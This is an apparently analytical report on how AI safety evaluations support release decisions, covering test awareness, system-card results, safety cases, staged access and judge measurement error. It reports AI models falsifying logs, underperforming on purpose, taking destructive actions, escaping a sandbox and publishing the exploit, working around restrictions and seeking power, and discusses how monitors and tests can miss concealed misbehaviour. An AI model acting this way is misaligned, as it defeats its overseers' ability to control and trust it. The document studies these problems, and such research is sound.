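Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI later found that o3 had acquired much of this awareness before any safety training, while OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to make it more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6%. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem by leaving out the anti-scheming training.

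Schoen and Nitishinskaya also looked at "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen from outside its story. They compared o3 near the end of its capability training with the version OpenAI released, which had been through ordinary alignment training:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
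| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose to avoid losing capabilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The log scenario looks like a great success, but the model may just have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which happened. In the other scenario, o3 ended up worse than it started. Metagaming in the impossible programming task fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%.

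### Gains from one Claude model to the next

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports on a test of how an AI agent behaves when it has access to a working computer system. The model takes over a half-finished task under time pressure, with no human to consult, and the task is hard to complete without side effects. The model fails if it takes an unauthorised destructive action, such as disrupting other users, or if it gives up without looking properly for a safe alternative.

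*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports total failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic breaks down the 0.8% into destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and giving up too easily in 0.5%. Opus 4.5 was released less than five months before the Mythos Preview card.

In this test, another model simulated the computer system. Anthropic also made a more realistic comparison using its own internal coding sessions. It chose sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut them off just before that point. It then had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each take the next action. According to the summary, the rate of destructive actions was 40–48% for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for Mythos Preview. These rates are high because Anthropic used only sessions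 in which a model had acted destructively, and it warns that the size of the gap depends heavily on which model's sessions it used.

The failure rate fell about tenfold between these two models in the artificial test, but destructive actions fell only by about half in material from real work. The anti-scheming study had a similar pattern. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and the tests within each pair measured somewhat different things, but a developer who looked only at the artificial tests might well overestimate the improvement in real work.

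Later models did not improve in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 says the model misreported its own coding work about a fifth as often as Mythos Preview. But it was easier to hijack with instructions hidden in material it read. When it operated a computer with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 7.14% of the time, compared with 0.46% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic then found Mythos 5 slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported Anthropic's best results yet on the automated audit, although Opus 5 made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

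A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm, either. If K fails a tenth as often but customers give it ten times as many tasks, it will fail just as many times. The failures may also be worse, because a highly capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet but judged the overall risk from misalignment to be higher than for earlier models, though still very low. In one test, an early version of Mythos Preview was told to try to break out of a sandbox. It succeeded, then posted details of the exploit on public websites without being asked.

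### Whether safety training lasts

Developers rarely stop training a model once it is safe. They may train it further to make it more helpful, and customers may retrain it for their own purposes. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether safety gains persist through further training.

Plaut used 144 simulated tasks in which an AI agent can cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't say by how much. Before safety training, one model guessed a new dose and entered it in the patient's record. After training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

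The plan had been to start with safe models and see whether helpfulness training spoiled them. But all 19 of the open-weight models that Plaut tried scored poorly on safety, mostly because they acted at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore took four small models, trained them for safety with DPO, and then trained them for helpfulness. Half the tasks were kept for testing. Two automated judges scored the agents from 0 to 3, and the judge that tested a model was never the one whose scores had trained it. Plaut measured how much of the safety gain survived as follows:

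persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Plaut found that an average of 84% of the safety gain survived later helpfulness training, a persistence of 0.84. The averages for individual models ranged from 64% to slightly over 100%. A model would have a persistence of 0.84 if it scored 2.5 after safety training only, 1.5 after helpfulness training only and 2.34 after both stages. In contrast, only about 4–11% of the helpfulness gain survived later safety training.

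Across all the ways Plaut trained the models, those that became safer also became less helpful, and a linear relationship between safety and helpfulness explained 77% of the variation. The models could have done well at both, for instance by looking up the missing information before acting, but they didn't learn to do so even when Plaut trained them for both goals at once. The safety gains may therefore not last, because a developer whose model has become timid has a good reason to retrain it.

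Plaut cautions that the models were far from the state of the art, that the study used only one set of tasks and one training method, and that the helpfulness training may just have been weak. Earlier chatbot researchers found that safety training was much less durable. A small number of hostile examples could remove it, and even harmless retraining sometimes weakened it. Plaut's result is encouraging for a developer who wants to make K more helpful, but it gives little assurance that K would stay safe if a customer tried to make it dangerous.

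### Safety scores that rise with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) argues that a rising safety score may only mean that the model has become more capable. The paper condensed each model's results on standard capability tests into a single score and checked how closely various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, so a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Others correlated negatively. For example, more capable models did worse on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge because they had more of it.

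Comparisons between generations of models are open to this criticism. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's gains both to changes in training and to a more powerful model's "increased capacity for discernment", but does not say how much each contributed. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 less aligned than its more capable recent models, as one would expect if capability accounted for much of a model's alignment.

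But capability can't be the whole explanation. In early 2025, more capable models were behaving worse, which is why Leike wrote his memo. Opus 4.8 is weaker overall than Mythos Preview, yet it reported more honestly on its own coding work. The clearest evidence comes from the anti-scheming study, which compared OpenAI's o3 with a version of it retrained to study a page of rules. The retrained version took covert actions about thirty times less often, a drop too large for a gain in capability to explain.

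If a model becomes safer because it is more capable, its users still benefit. But improvements that would have come anyway give a developer no reason to put more effort into safety training. However, developers can't count on greater capability to fix every safety problem. OpenAI expects scheming to become more dangerous as models improve, because better models will probably be better at it.

### Trusting the tests that show the gains

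Nearly all the gains reported so far are improvements in test results, so a critic who thinks safety evaluations are unreliable can reasonably doubt those gains too.

An improvement from 13% to 0.4% is far too large to be noise, so concealment is a much more serious worry than random error. OpenAI acknowledges that training might eliminate scheming or might teach a model to hide it better, and that "both outcomes look the same from the outside". In the earlier example of the automated judge, better concealment would raise the judge's miss rate while lowering the amount of harm it measured.

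Leike offers useful but partial evidence that awareness of being tested wasn't hiding much bad behaviour in Opus 4.5. During development, Anthropic removed a dataset that was making the model much more aware of being tested, and the finished model was both less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been preventing a lot of bad behaviour, misalignment should have increased. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Leike says he can't speak for other companies' models. The result may not hold for all of Anthropic's models either. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a secondhand summary, reports that when researchers suppressed that model's internal signs of awareness, deceptive behaviour increased by more than it had in earlier models.

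When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found the model trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to gain access it shouldn't have, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. The rate was no better than for Mythos 5, but it is reassuring about ordinary work. It is less reassuring about unusual situations. In a later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote of "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

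Leike qualifies his optimism by noting that researchers can still read and understand what their models produce, which lets them create training data and check whether the training has worked. He calls this alignment "on easy mode". Once models do work that people can't follow, he expects developers to be raising scores on tests they can't inspect and only partly trust. He says nobody has solved that problem yet.

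## The case against letting pre-release tests carry the decision

Suppose Model K has done well on every test since its safety training. Some critics would still object to releasing K based on those results, though they disagree about what to do instead. Some think no set of tests could show that K is safe, so developers should hold off on releasing it. Others think K's safety depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with what protections, so much of the evidence has to come from observing it in use.

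### Why tests can't set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue against relying mainly on tests. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. In their account, arguments that a model is safe often assume that a model which shows no sign of a capability in tests can't cause harm with it, and that testers will see weaker "precursor" capabilities before dangerous ones appear.

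They object to the first assumption because a model's failure on a test puts an upper bound on its ability only if testers know they got the best out of it, and nobody has a principled way to tell. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, for example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. The Naptime project then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A model that can do most parts of a dangerous task might also learn the missing parts from material it reads while working.

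How much this matters depends on the source of the danger. For misuse, K's developer only needs to know what attackers could get K to do, and testers more skilled than every likely attacker could find that out. But if K itself were misaligned, the developer would need to know what K could do on its own, which might be more than any tester could get it to do. K might also underperform on purpose. Training it on examples of hacking could force it to show skills that people already have, but not attacks that no person has thought of, because nobody could write the examples.

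The second assumption is that a "safety buffer", or gap, will separate the precursor from the dangerous capability and give developers time to react. Suppose K's developer runs a precursor test each time the computing power used for training doubles. If the dangerous capability arrives only after a fourfold increase beyond the precursor, the developer will get a warning in time. If a 50% increase is enough, there is roughly a 40% chance that no test falls in the gap. More frequent testing would fix this, but it wouldn't help if one advance produced both capabilities. Barnett and Thiergart see no reason to count on capabilities arriving in a convenient order.

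Forecasting matters most for misalignment, because a powerful misaligned model could do catastrophic harm during training or internal use, before testers have finished. For misuse, a developer can test the finished model and decide not to release it. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations should not be the main way to ensure safety. They think alarming results could help build support for restricting some kinds of AI development until developers have better arguments for safety.

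Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports, citing Axios, that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI worry that the companies' most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some researchers question whether to keep training more capable models before better safety methods exist.

### How far the argument for restraint goes

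Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't prove an upper bound, but few readiness decisions need one that covers every possible user. K's developer could make a narrower claim, for example that nobody with $100,000 and ordinary customer access could use K to break into a well-defended network. Testers can check this fairly well by spending more than $100,000 and giving themselves advantages that customers lack, such as a version of K that never refuses. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current evaluations fall well short of it. They also point out that the claim depends on attackers never getting the same advantages, so it would no longer hold if someone stole K's weights or the developer published them. Even the best testers also might not match a hostile state.

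The GPT-4 Turbo example is also less worrying than it looks, because the first harness was poor and a good one may leave less capability undiscovered. If skilled testers improve K's harness several times and gain less each time, the developer has some evidence that K is near its limit. But in AISI's tests, performance did not level off with larger token budgets.

Supporters of restraint also have to say what would end it. If observed behaviour can never show that a model is safe, more behavioural tests during a pause won't show it either. Barnett and Thiergart limit their claim to the current approach, in which testers infer capabilities from behaviour, so a different kind of evidence could change their conclusion. But in 2024 they knew of no way, even in theory, to measure a model's underlying tendencies.

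Developers can still use a bad test result to justify holding a model back, even if a good result can't justify releasing it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to press reports quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission.

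### Safety as a property of the whole system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, criticize model testing for a different reason. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a link or an attachment. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input, so developers can make the model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails.

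Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about synthetic biology in general. K could therefore pass a test of refusals and still help someone do harm without a jailbreak. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. They think testers shouldn't try to find out whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes", and should instead give early warning of what attackers could soon do. They also doubt that developers will look very hard for ways to misuse their own models, since a developer that built the strongest possible attack with its model would then have to admit to releasing a dangerous product.

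Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. A reply, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with many of their points but objects to their blanket claim, because some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it.

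AI agents have weakened the argument somewhat. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake web page and collects the passwords has information about the whole scheme and could refuse to take part, although an attacker might still split the work between several sessions. When an agent deletes files without being asked, its own tendencies are a large part of the problem.

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how other industries combine testing with evidence from use. Drug companies test a drug in stages before selling it, and doctors, patients and manufacturers then report side effects to a public database. Such reports helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Health authorities then issued a warning and changed their dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

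Drug trials can miss rare side effects because they include too few people. If a side effect strikes one patient in 50,000, a trial of 10,000 people has an 82% chance of including no cases. Among a million patients, there would be about 20 cases.

Weidinger and colleagues also want evidence from use to improve the tests. Monitoring might show, for example, that K writes working code that users often misunderstand. The developer could then add a test of how easy the code is to read. But by December 2023, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people interact with the system.

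New drugs go through strict trials before anyone can sell them, so the comparison with medicine doesn't favour light testing. It also makes AI look a little better than it should. A drug has a stated purpose and stays the same for years, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything and its developer may replace it within months. A good record of use therefore goes out of date much faster for a model than for a drug.

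### Whether the institution is ready

A system can also be unready because of the organisation that will use it. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two projects in a large public school system that worked technically but stalled before wider use.

One project estimated children's body measurements from photographs so that staff could refer children who might need help. The team had an early model within two months, but then took more than six months to arrange data collection at additional schools. The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before allowing wider use, reviewers asked for limits on who could see the risk scores, safeguards against stigmatising labels and a formal way of referring children to qualified staff.

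Legara and colleagues recommend checking an institution's procedures, data, capacity for human oversight, long-term funding and legal position. A gap in any of these may stop deployment, limit it to a pilot or just need monitoring. For instance, an institution may have to stop if it has no clear legal right to share the data, but could still run a pilot if only a few operators have been trained. They don't claim that two cases validate the framework, and they set no numerical thresholds. Still, the checks cover problems that a more accurate model wouldn't fix, such as having nobody available to examine a child.

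Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call safety "an emergent property of the deployment stack". They worry most about whether an organisation can notice its own mistakes. After many good experiences, people may trust a system more than the evidence warrants, and the staff meant to check it may lack the time or authority. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but the worry is serious for anyone who hopes to learn from use. Monitoring in use, like testing, misses some failures. If a hospital's doctors stop checking K's answers, they will report fewer errors even if K is making more.

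### The long-running model of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed behaviour that OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The general-purpose model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI monitored its use. When earlier models met a restriction in their computing environment, they would stop and return to the user, but the new model often kept looking for a way around it. Sometimes each step looked acceptable but the whole sequence led to something OpenAI would not have approved.

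OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it and alert the user. To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention since.

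This is good evidence for learning from limited use. OpenAI found a kind of failure that its tests had missed, and it could stop the model before many people had access. It also reports that improving the model on the new tests led to safer behaviour in later use. Developers seldom publish this kind of evidence about whether their tests are valid.

At least one of the failures happened during an internal evaluation on a public research benchmark, so longer tests might have exposed the problem before employees relied on the model for practical work. The model also published material during that failure. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but outsiders had already seen and used it. The material was harmless, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous.

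OpenAI also gives no failure rates. The replay was an imperfect test because the model doesn't always attempt the same thing twice. The quiet weeks afterwards are reassuring only if the monitors would have caught a serious problem. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month, so whatever OpenAI had learned from this model did not prevent a much worse incident elsewhere in the company.

### How a safety case combines evidence

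A developer who doesn't want to depend on one kind of evidence can combine several in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and that each one applies to a system in a given context. An argument that K is safe in a sandbox therefore doesn't show that K is safe for the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and the proposal covers decisions about internal use.

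OpenAI's September proposal for training runs illustrates what such a case might contain. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three technical parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. The developer would remove training tasks that reward cheating, test its own sandboxes for weaknesses by attacking them, and keep records that nobody can alter. The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for deployment.

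卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* also describes the proposal's rules for making the decision. Someone other than the safety case's author writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

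Suppose K's developer estimates a 1% chance that K attempts something seriously harmful during a training run, a 5% chance that the attempt gets past the sandbox, and a 10% chance that the monitors then miss it. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 20,000 chance of an undetected escape. That is much lower than any of the three figures alone, but all three come largely from evaluations. If each is too low by a factor of three, the true chance is 27 times higher, or about 1 in 740. The figures may not be independent either, because a model clever enough to escape from a sandbox may also be better at avoiding monitors.

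Some parts of the case depend more directly on evaluations. Apollo will assess four claims to complement OpenAI's safety cases. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of these claims is that strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion. The monitors have a similar weakness. OpenAI wants them to have high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour, but the long-running model misbehaved in ways OpenAI had not seen before.

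thezvi calls OpenAI's list of measures a good one to aim for but doesn't think that completing it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The rules also depend on the people who apply them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted by thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies aren't careful enough and that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to culture.

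A safety case at least lets reviewers see which conclusions depend on which tests, so they can ask for more protection where the tests are weakest. OpenAI already shifts its protections this way, relying more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet protects people even if the developer has misjudged the model, though someone still has to test whether the isolation works.

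### Evidence that arrives after exposure

The main objection to learning from use is that the evidence comes too late for the people who provide it. In the drug example, doctors could find the side effect only because some patients suffered it. That may be acceptable for a treatable illness, but not for a pandemic or a model that escaped human control, where there might be no chance to learn from the first case. Keeping the model inside the company doesn't remove the danger, because developing and testing capable models carries its own risks, as OpenAI acknowledges.

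Supporters of staged access reply that a developer can keep exposure small while it learns. Suppose K does some harm once in every 2,000 uses. The developer allows 1,000 uses by employees, then 10,000 by vetted customers, and only then a million by the public. K has a 39% chance of doing harm at least once during the first stage, and a more than 99% chance by the end of the second. If the monitors notice every failure and the developer stops at the first, K does harm once instead of about 500 times.

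Real monitors miss some failures. If they catch a share d of them, K will fail 1/d times on average, counting the first failure they catch. With monitors that catch only 20%, that is five failures, still far better than 500 if each does modest damage. But if a single failure would be a catastrophe, stopping after the first is no use. Small stages are also unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If K fails once in 10 million uses, the first 11,000 uses have only about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, and the 3/n bound limits what the developer can conclude from a clean record.

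Staged access is more useful if the developer can learn from near misses. An agent that tries and fails to escape a sandbox does no damage, but the attempt gives the developer important information. Developers can look for such attempts during internal use and even in simulated deployment, before any customer has access. This works if serious failures usually follow milder ones that monitors can detect. Barnett and Thiergart doubt the equivalent assumption about dangerous capabilities, and a misaligned model might have good reason to behave well until it had more access.

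The early stages also reveal less about misuse, because employees and vetted customers are the least likely to attempt it. And staging requires that the developer can revoke access. It can suspend an account or withdraw K from its customers, but it can't recall published weights.

Someone also has to approve the first stage before K has any record of use. At that point the developer has to rely on containment, experience with earlier models and K's pre-release test results. If a single failure in that stage could be catastrophic, the decision still depends heavily on those results.

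## Whether measurement error hides real improvements

Suppose Model K gives a harmful response to 2% of test requests, and further safety training reduces this to 1%. The developer and anyone deciding whether to give K wider access want to know whether the training worked. They cannot see the true rates, so they rely on the verdicts of an automated judge, some of which are wrong.

### How an imperfect judge shrinks a gain

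Let θ be the true share of harmful responses, m the judge's miss rate on single responses and f its false alarm rate. The judge flags most of the harmful responses and a few of the harmless ones:

observed rate = (1 − m)θ + f(1 − θ)

If m is 10% and f is 5%, K scores 6.7% before the training and 5.85% after it, so a halving of harm looks like a reduction of about an eighth. The reason is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

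observed rate = f + (1 − m − f)θ

Because of false alarms, even a model that never did any harm would score 5%. The measured change in the score is the real change multiplied by 1 − m − f, here 0.85, where m is the miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

The floor does more damage than the shrinking. The number of false alarms varies randomly from one batch of responses to the next, and this variation can easily swamp a small real difference. The last column below gives the number of responses the judge would have to grade from each version of K for an 80% chance of detecting the halving, using a two-sided test at the 5% level:

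| Judge | Score when θ = 2% | Score when θ = 1% | Responses needed per version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perfect | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2,300 |
| 10% misses, no false alarms | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2,600 |
| No misses, 5% false alarms | 6.9% | 5.95% | 10,500 |
| 10% misses, 5% false alarms | 6.7% | 5.85% | 12,800 |

False alarms cause nearly all the extra work, whereas the miss rate mattered more for a single pass-or-fail assessment. The table also suggests a fairly easy remedy, which is to have people check every flagged response and discard the false alarms. The developer then needs only about 2,600 responses from each version, of which people have to read about 170 from the first and 150 from the second.

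Large improvements are still easy to detect. With K's judge, the thirtyfold drop in the anti-scheming study would look like a threefold one, from 16% to 5.3%, but about 130 responses per version would be enough to detect the drop. Measurement error mostly hides modest gains in models that are already fairly safe.

A developer also needs less evidence to choose between two versions than to prove that the new one is better. With 1,000 responses from each, the safer version of K would get the better score about 78% of the time, compared with 97% if the judge were perfect. A 78% chance of choosing the safer version is good enough for many training decisions, though probably not for a public claim that K's failure rate has halved.

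### Correcting the score

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can undo their average effect:

θ = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automated judges and point out that a raw score can be biased in either direction. For K's judge, the two kinds of error cancel when the true failure rate is one third. A model looks worse than it is below that rate and better above it.

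When failures are rare, a small error in f can change the corrected estimate a lot. K's observed rate of 6.7% gives an estimate of 2% if f is 5%, 3.1% if f is 4%, and 0.8% if f is 6%. With f at 6%, the estimate for the retrained version is slightly below zero, which is impossible. To estimate f to within one percentage point, the developer would need people to label about 1,800 harmless responses.

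The estimated difference between the two versions varies much less. It stays close to one percentage point whether the developer takes f to be 4%, 5% or 6%, because the same error affects both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The developer may therefore know that training removed about one harmful response in every hundred without knowing how many remain, which usually matters more when deciding whether to release the system.

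Lee and colleagues also calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and about 200 human-labelled examples are enough to get an interval 10 percentage points wide. That might be narrow enough to compare chatbots with middling scores, but it is far too wide to distinguish 2% from 1%. They recommend starting with a small pilot, perhaps 10 labels of each kind, and then allocating the remaining labels where they will narrow the interval most. For a model like K, nearly all of the remaining labels should go to harmless responses, because most of the uncertainty comes from f.

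In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) used the correction in a safety study. They had seven models administer a sandboxed Linux system and looked for power-seeking, such as a model giving itself access that its task didn't require. The models completed 2,800 tasks in all, some under a threat of termination. The judge flagged 51 tasks (1.8%). People rejected 11 of those flags, which implies a false alarm rate of about 0.4%. The models' corrected rates ranged from 0% to 5.6%. GPT-5-mini's rate fell from about 0.8% to 0.28%, so false alarms may account for most of its apparent power-seeking.

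The correction took about half a percentage point off most models' scores, which is right only if the judge wrongly flags all models equally often, and it may not. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, had the highest rate. Azarm and colleagues thought that some of its flagged behaviour was hallucination, because it kept starting tasks that nobody had assigned yet.

Azarm and colleagues have weaker support for their estimate that the judge's miss rate is zero. The judge caught every run in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, but such blatant cases are easy to catch. Reviewers also agreed with every "harmless" verdict they checked, but the researchers assumed that the reviewers would have agreed with all 2,749. If the judge had missed power-seeking in only 1% of those tasks, the true total would be about 67 instead of 40.

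Error rates can also change with the kind of request. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) audited seven automated safety judges on 37,660 responses to Chinese questions. A panel of models supplied the reference labels, and three safety experts checked samples of them. On adversarial requests, no judge had both the highest recall and the fewest false alarms. When attackers used acrostics, in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message, all seven judges caught fewer unsafe responses. A developer who corrected the results of an attack test using a value of m measured on ordinary requests would underestimate the harm.

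### Disagreement between judges

One judge may classify a response as harmful when another would not. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much this matters on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the study. Messing collected four models' responses to 36 of the benchmark's demonstration prompts and had three automated judges grade 141 of the responses, varying the wording of the judges' instructions and repeating the grading.

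The judges found 94% of the responses safe. They disagreed mostly about the remaining borderline cases, where it was unclear whether a refusal went far enough. Messing estimated how much each part of the procedure contributed to the uncertainty in the average safety score. The choice of judge contributed 43.8%, and differences in how judges reacted to particular responses or wordings of their instructions contributed another 29%. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

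A developer who uses one judge and one set of instructions can reduce measurement error a lot by adding judges. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would cut the standard error (the typical size of the random error in the average) by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating everything eight times would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only about another 5%. If the budget can't grow, grading fewer responses with more judges would still reduce the error by 9%.

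Grading more responses with the same judge helps much less, because a lenient judge stays lenient however many responses it grades. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A 95% confidence interval should contain the value it estimates 95% of the time. With one judge, one set of instructions and 2,000 comparisons, the interval contained that value only 78% of the time, because it had narrowed around that judge's average. The experiment concerned general preferences, but the statistical problem is the same for safety.

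Using several judges makes part of each judge's bias more like random error, which averaging reduces, but averaging does not reduce a bias that all the judges share. Messing's target in the Chatbot Arena experiment was the average across the whole panel of judges and instructions, so an interval could contain the target every time even if the panel as a whole was wrong. Only a comparison with reliable human labels, or with cases whose answers are known, would reveal a shared bias.

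### The form of the question

The form of a question can change a safety score more than most training improvements would. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on benchmarks for social bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). After exclusions, the main study had 60,112 scored responses.

In a smaller experiment, five models answered the same questions twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The share of answers that resisted sycophancy was 33.7% in the multiple-choice form and 53.3% in the open form. On the bias benchmark, the share of safe answers was 94.3% in the multiple-choice form and 99.2% in the open form. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while an automated judge graded the open ones, so the scoring may explain part of the difference.

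Gringras also compared direct questions with three harnesses. One let the model work in steps with simple tools, and another added a second copy of the model as a critic. Each of these changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer each part separately and then combined the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points. The splitting usually removed the answer options, so the model in effect worked on an open question for most of the task and then had to pick an option at the end. Gringras suspects that much of the drop was a measurement artefact.

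Map-reduce affected models' scores differently, so developers can't rely on it to compare models. On the same sycophancy questions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8. The form of the question also changed the ranking, with GPT-5.2 best on multiple-choice sycophancy questions and Opus 4.6 best on open ones. If a developer switched from one form to the other between two versions of K, the change could hide a real improvement or make it look as though K had improved when it hadn't.

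Scoring rules had similar effects. Gringras found that identifying refusals by keywords instead of with an automated judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four out of five exploratory findings. During development, a bug in a text-matching rule produced a false gap of 48 points on a factual test. Gringras found the error by reading the responses alongside their scores.

The estimated reliability of a combined score across the four benchmarks was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, so the score could be nearly worthless or very good. Gringras concludes that developers should not use a single combined score to decide whether to deploy a model. Opus 4.6 helped build the software that tested it, but the drop under map-reduce was still 5.6 points when that model was excluded. The benchmarks cover relatively mild harms, and whether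 tests for catastrophic risks are as sensitive to format remains an open question.

### Runs and machines

Most of the good evidence on random variation comes from capability tests of coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs faults in real software. They used two harnesses and two randomness settings, and repeated each combination ten times, for 60,000 runs. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One model's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4% with the same harness and randomness setting.

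Setting the randomness to zero did not help. Small numerical differences in how the computers process a model still make its runs diverge, often within the first few percent of the text it produces. An agent that opens a different file first may try a completely different repair. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on professional software, one agent's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started in the same state each time.

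Averaging repeated runs reduces this kind of error. If a benchmark score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Repeated runs also show how consistently a system succeeds. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but it solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. For a dangerous capability, the 52.9% is the more relevant figure, because an attacker can keep trying. A developer testing a safeguard that has to hold every time would want to know how often it held in all of the attempts.

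The spread in percentage points doesn't transfer directly to safety tests, where failure rates are usually much lower. If K truly fails on 2% of requests and a test has 500 independent requests, the standard deviation is about 0.6 points. Ten runs would typically produce scores from about 1% to 3%, even with a perfect judge. This spread is smaller in percentage points than the coding agents', but it is wide enough to hide a real halving of the failure rate or to make an unchanged rate appear to have halved.

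The computers that run a test can add a more consistent error. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic used the same model, harness and tasks at six settings that differed only in the memory and processing power available. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher at the most generous setting than at the strictest.

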